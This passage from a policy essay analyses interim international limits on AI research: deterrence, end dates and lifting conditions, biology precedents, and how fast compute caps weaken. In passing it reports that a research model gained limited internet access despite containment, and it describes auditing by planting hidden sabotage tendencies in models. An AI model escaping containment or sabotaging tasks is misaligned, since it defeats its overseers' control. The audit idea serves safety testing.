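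Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these complaints are really about the race, which would tempt states to sabotage each other with or without a theory of deterrence. They see MAIM as a way to make that temptation more predictable until states can build a system of inspections. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks states would leave each other alone without MAIM. It is a less convincing argument for relying on MAIM when states could negotiate a limit, because a limit with inspectors would supply the information that the threat of sabotage depends on.

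MAIM also conflicts with better security. Companies are trying to protect their models from theft, and the same defences keep out saboteurs. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states against hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, making the AI industry resilient so that an attack would achieve little. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. An interim limit fits that approach more easily, since neither side would have to leave its data centres exposed to the other.

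### States and groups outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. On those figures, a one-year limit between the two countries could work without anyone else, but a ten-year limit would need others to join.

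Countries outside the agreement would cause problems even before they caught up with its members in AI. Researchers could move there, companies could send forbidden projects there, and cheaper foreign services could lead firms in member states to oppose the limit. To encourage these countries to join, MIRI proposes offering them access to supervised computing clusters and help with costs. Those that stayed out would be unable to buy AI chips or sell their AI services to members. MIRI's draft also makes each state responsible for its own part of a divided project. If a company in one country hires a researcher in a second who operates chips in a third, all three governments have to stop the work.

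Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to deal with because no government controls them after release. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by about three months. If a closed model learned to do AI research alone and the gap stayed that small, anyone could download a comparable model within months. Sanctions and air strikes would not work against thousands of anonymous users who each have a copy.

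The gap would probably close more slowly if the leaders stopped, because followers learn from them. Gan assumes that a follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so a six-month gap takes 12 months to close in the example. Benchmarks may also miss skills that matter for long research projects. Still, governments would have very little time after the first closed model crossed the line.

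The United States and China could forbid developers on their territory to release the weights of any model able to automate AI research. The ban would have to start before such a model came out, and it would hurt the many businesses that rely on cheap models they can adapt. Supervised access to a hosted version could replace some of what they lost. For models already in circulation, the only control left is over the chips a group would need to train a frontier model.

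## Setting the end date and the conditions for lifting the limit

Drafters can end an interim limit on a fixed date, let the parties vote on renewing it, or keep it in force until some condition holds. The choice matters most when the parties disagree, because it can favour either the side that wants to resume the research or the side that wants to wait. Suppose the United States and China adopt a limit, and after a year China wants to continue it but the United States does not. The limit ends if it was set for one year. It also ends if renewal needs both votes, so between two parties a renewal clause adds little except a scheduled meeting. If the limit lasts until both governments certify that the research is safe, it continues, because China can refuse to certify.

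An agreement with a fixed term, like the five-year SALT I Interim Agreement, is the easiest to sign because each government knows how much it is giving up. When an agreement has more parties, a majority can decide whether to renew it and may remove the end date altogether. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years from 1970. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons lost some of their leverage over those that had promised to disarm.

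A temporary halt can also become permanent because nobody has the votes to end it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set the catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season and promised to reassess the decision by 1990. Changing the limits takes a three-quarters majority, which the whaling countries have never had, so the halt is still in force even though some whale populations are now large. Many of its supporters have come to oppose whaling on principle. Norway hunts under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

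### What "until it is safe" would require

Most live proposals for limiting AI research would last until a condition holds, but few of them name anyone to judge whether it does.

| Proposal | The limit would last until | Who would certify this |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | There is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Not stated |
| Brakel's statement for the Future of Life Institute | "the research to make it safe has been done" | Not stated |
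| Khanna's planned bill | Federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves | The agency |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Alignment research has a long record of success, with other safeguards in place | Left to the parties |

The condition in Brakel's statement is the hardest of the four to apply, because research on a safety problem has no natural end and a company could say after any successful experiment that the work was done.

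Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt they propose once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think all this could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

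The parties to a treaty could measure consensus with a survey. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from the main AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The parties might agree that consensus exists when that share falls below 5%. They would also have to decide who may answer, because many of the best-informed researchers work for AI companies and would profit from lifting the limit, and a government could ask its own scientists to answer as it wished.

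Tests would be harder to manipulate. For example, one team could plant hidden faults in copies of a model, such as a tendency to sabotage certain tasks, and an independent team could try to find them. If the second team finds every fault in 59 separate trials, the parties can be 95% confident that its methods miss fewer than 5% of such faults, since a team that missed 5% would have only a 4.8% chance of a perfect score (0.95<sup>59</sup>). Showing with the same confidence that the methods miss fewer than 1% would take 299 trials without a miss. However, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and the models tested would be weaker than those the limit blocks.

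That last problem affects every condition based on evidence, because a ban on stronger models also bans the experiments that would show whether safety methods work on them. The parties could lift the limit a little, test the resulting models, and tighten it again if the tests go badly. But reversing a step is difficult because, as *The Closing Window* points out, a state could delete a dangerous model and be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy, since even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. The parties therefore need the evidence for each step before training starts.

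The governments could let a joint scientific panel decide only whether the agreed tests had been passed, and keep the decision to lift the limit for themselves. The panel would be under less pressure, and a government that ignored its findings would have to explain why.

### Recombinant DNA: from a halt to graded containment

Biologists once halted some of their own research and lifted the halt within months. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

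In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. It was voluntary, but researchers generally complied. The signatories also planned how to replace it, asking the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and proposing an international meeting early the next year.

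About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the risk, and to keep deferring the riskiest experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would be less likely to cause harm.

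The NIH turned this into binding conditions for its grants in June 1976. It set four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest germs. It also set three levels of biological containment, based on how weak the host bacteria were. Riskier experiments needed a more secure laboratory, weaker bacteria or both, and a few kinds of work were still prohibited. Companies mostly followed the guidelines, although they did not have to.

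Scientists then tested whether the strict rules were necessary, using laboratories with the highest level of containment. NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria hardly ever infected the mice, although the virus itself infects them easily. The NIH had begun to relax its guidelines that year, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed few special precautions.

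*Mirror Life* relays the argument of a critic, Titus, that imagined disasters have repeatedly led to calls for bans, from recombinant DNA to genetically modified organisms. Titus argues that these technologies brought benefits without the disasters, and that the resulting policies outlasted the panic. The history of recombinant DNA only partly fits this account. The fears turned out to be exaggerated, though nobody knew that in 1974. But the general halt lasted seven months, and the rules that replaced it became looser as evidence came in.

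An AI agreement could copy the graded containment by allowing banned research under controls, one category at a time, starting with small experiments in sealed data centres. The comparison is weaker because hardly any company had money at stake in 1974, although Berg and his colleagues wanted to do the experiments they were stopping. It is also weaker because the NIH could trust a P4 laboratory to hold a weakened bacterium, whereas one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access in September 2026 despite the company's precautions.

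### The pause on gain-of-function research

A later halt in biology went less smoothly. The kind of gain-of-function research that worries governments makes a germ more dangerous in order to study it. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets through the air. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

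American government laboratories had a series of accidents in the summer of 2014. On 17 October, the Obama administration stopped new funding for any project that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government had weighed the risks and adopted a new policy.

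The word "mammals" made the pause cover work that few people had meant to stop. MERS does not naturally infect ordinary mice, so scientists who want to test a vaccine in mice first adapt the virus to them, which makes it more harmful to a mammal. The pause halted 21 projects, but officials could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Over the next three years they exempted ten of the projects, five on flu and five on MERS. A ban on AI that "improves AI" might at first also stop work that governments consider worth continuing, so an agreement needs an exemption procedure that works from the start.

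The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after 38 months. In its place, a committee of the US health department reviewed proposals for research likely to create more dangerous versions of germs that could cause a pandemic. It reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years. Critics complained that the funding agencies decided which proposals to send it and that the committee's members were anonymous.

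President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025 that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a stricter policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) describes a 120-day deadline for the policy and says that "subjective interpretation" of earlier rules let researchers evade oversight. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without a policy.

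The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. The old approach was built around a limited list of germs, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). The new policy instead defines the research it covers by seven outcomes, which include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist drugs and recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving such an outcome if it could seriously harm society. A single outside body reviews borderline projects, ideally within 90 days.

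Some of the details would suit an AI agreement. A result counts as a potential outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if it is possible but highly unlikely. Researchers who unexpectedly produce banned work must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is harmless, and those who make a false statement can lose federal funding for up to five years.

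The suspension was to last until the agencies had published their own guidance and set up the reviews. Their deadline is 16 January 2027, and if they take until then, the suspension will have lasted more than 20 months. The policy applies only to federally funded institutions and projects, and the government concedes that stopping privately funded work will require legislation. Computer-only research stays legal in most cases, though Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor AI's use in biology. One expert told Infection Control Today (2026) that the government should have explained which gap another oversight committee fills.

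Both gain-of-function halts lasted until officials finished a policy, and ending them required no new evidence about viruses. An AI limit that lasted "until an international regulator exists" could drag on in the same way, and a government that liked the limit would have a reason to work slowly on creating the regulator. A drafter could include wider exemptions that take effect on a set date if the regulator does not exist by then.

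### Mirror life: asking for a limit before anyone can break it

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost only one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism built entirely from the opposite forms. Individual mirror molecules already exist and may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium might escape immune systems and natural predators for the same reason, according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

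In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerged that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. The WHO expects that nobody will be able to make one for at least a decade. All research with that goal appears to have stopped, according to an article in Think Global Health. The scientists who gave up such work lost a long-term ambition, but no product or income.

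The condition for lifting the restraint on mirror life is also easier to test than the ones for AI. Researchers can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, or try antibiotics on them, without the risk of making a mirror organism. Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* describes grants for such experiments. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told the magazine that the evidence that mirror life would evade immune systems was weak, because short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animals. If more experiments support his view, the case for restraint will weaken.

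Scientists disagree more about how far ahead of the danger to draw the line. Some would forbid making a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, while others want one for making drugs. Sebastian Oehm, co-founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, argues against drawing the line "just before the final bad outcome", because even a small breach would then put the world at risk. Ting Zhu of Westlake University, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. He and others think a broad moratorium on early-stage research would be premature, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

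Official bodies have mostly sided with the scientists who want early limits. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and that the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that none had followed. In March 2026 the *Mirror Life* brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define red lines. The US policy of July 2026 went further and barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms by listing it as dangerous gain-of-function research. A ban under the Biological Weapons Convention is still only an idea.

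In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for the think tank RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject the usual advice to adjust the rules as a technology develops. They expect few reliable warning signs, and think the first successful experiment may already make containment impossible. They want the United States to work with China from the start, and to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects others of trying.

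The argument about mirror bacteria also applies to AI that can improve AI without people. Neither existed in December 2026. But a limit set well short of the danger would cost AI companies far more than it would cost biologists. Biologists can stop well before making a mirror bacterium and keep nearly all the benefits of mirror molecules, while AI companies already earn money from the steps that lead to self-improvement.

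### How fast a fixed compute cap weakens

A limit that relies on a compute threshold becomes weaker every month, whatever its end date. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every *h* months, a cap *C* is worth

*C* × 2<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

after *t* months, measured by what that much compute could achieve on the first day. With *h* = 8, the cap permits twice the effective training after eight months and four times as much after sixteen.

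Estimates of *h* vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the newest paper to review them, still includes a figure of 8.4 months from a 2024 study of 231 language models. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so after sixteen months the cap could have weakened by a factor of 2.2 to 12. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 per year, also from a 2024 study.

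More recent estimates are further apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at about 1.6 times a year if the data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, tries to include post-training and better data. Its best guess is a rough 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It measures how fast the compute requirement falls for matching a level that other models have already reached.

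The table applies four of these rates to MIRI's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Halving time | Worth after 16 months | Worth after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 17.7 months | 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2024 study | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 months | 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
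| MIRI | 60× | 2.0 months | 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

At Epoch AI's rate, a training run at the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve after one year what took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the start. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. After two years, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would achieve what took the full cap at the start, and 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, can perform that many operations in about a week. At the 2024 study's rate, this hundredfold gain would take more than four and a half years.

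A limit on research should slow these rates, and so should the cap itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but could account for a gain of less than 100 times in small training runs. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, capabilities would stop rising some time after compute did.

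Better data does not depend on scale in the same way. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and Epoch AI mentions an early example that kept 97% of the large model's abilities for about 3% of its training compute. MIRI's cap lies below the frontier and leaves existing large models in use, so developers would have plenty of large models to use for this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that more compute drove most of the progress at the frontier, while the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. A cap below the frontier would therefore probably weaken quickly until small models matched the best existing ones, and more slowly after that.

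The same paper finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability. A compute cap that holds back one laboratory may therefore hardly affect another, and its effect could also differ between countries.

The parties could write regular cuts to the compute cap into the agreement. To keep the cap equally strict, they would have to lower it every three months by 22% at the 2024 study's rate, or by 44% at Epoch AI's. Nobody knows which rate is right, so they could start with the smaller cut and let the technical body adjust it after retraining a standard model with the best known methods. Without such cuts, the cap should have a short term. If the parties can tolerate a doubling in what it permits, the term should be about eight months on the 2024 study's estimate and less than four on Epoch AI's.

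### Lapsing too soon or lasting too long

If a limit lapses before safeguards exist, much of the damage may be permanent. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates how reversible various setbacks to future restraint would be. He considers algorithmic progress and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to undo, but classes company influence and a state's refusal to accept inspectors as reversible. On this view, ending a limit a year too early may be impossible to correct, unlike ending it a year too late.

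Lifting the limit all at once would add a danger, because training runs could suddenly become much larger. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. If companies kept buying chips at that pace during a two-year limit, the first training run afterwards could be 25 times as large as the last one before the limit. Developers would skip the intermediate sizes at which they might have noticed a problem. Raising the cap in steps, for example by tripling it each time, with tests between steps, would avoid the jump.

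Keeping a limit too long also does harm. If it delays a cure, patients will die who could have been saved, and inspectors would still have access to private research after the need for inspections had ended. As Gan's example showed, a pause also becomes less stable as countries add chips. Some governments would then start to cheat or leave, as Norway and Japan did over whaling, and countries would be more suspicious of the next request for a temporary limit.

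A limit may no longer be justified even while the research is still dangerous, because the case for extending it depends on how much safer another year would make the research. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from resuming is 10% after one year of safety work, 6% after two and 5.9% after three. The second year removes four percentage points of risk and the third only a tenth of a point, so a government that valued the second year highly might reasonably refuse the third. Scher and colleagues could answer that 5.9% is still unacceptable, and that safety research that looks stuck may advance later. If the agreement required an annual report on what the extra time had achieved, the parties could at least focus their argument on how much another year would reduce the risk.

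The default could also change over time. For example, a limit might run for two years and then continue in six-month periods unless both governments agreed to end it or the scientific panel found that the agreed tests had been passed. In this phase, neither government could restart the race by refusing to vote. After five years, the limit would end in steps unless both governments chose to renew it. This schedule would let a government that feared a permanent ban know by when it could get out, while giving one that feared an early lapse five years to produce the evidence for renewal.
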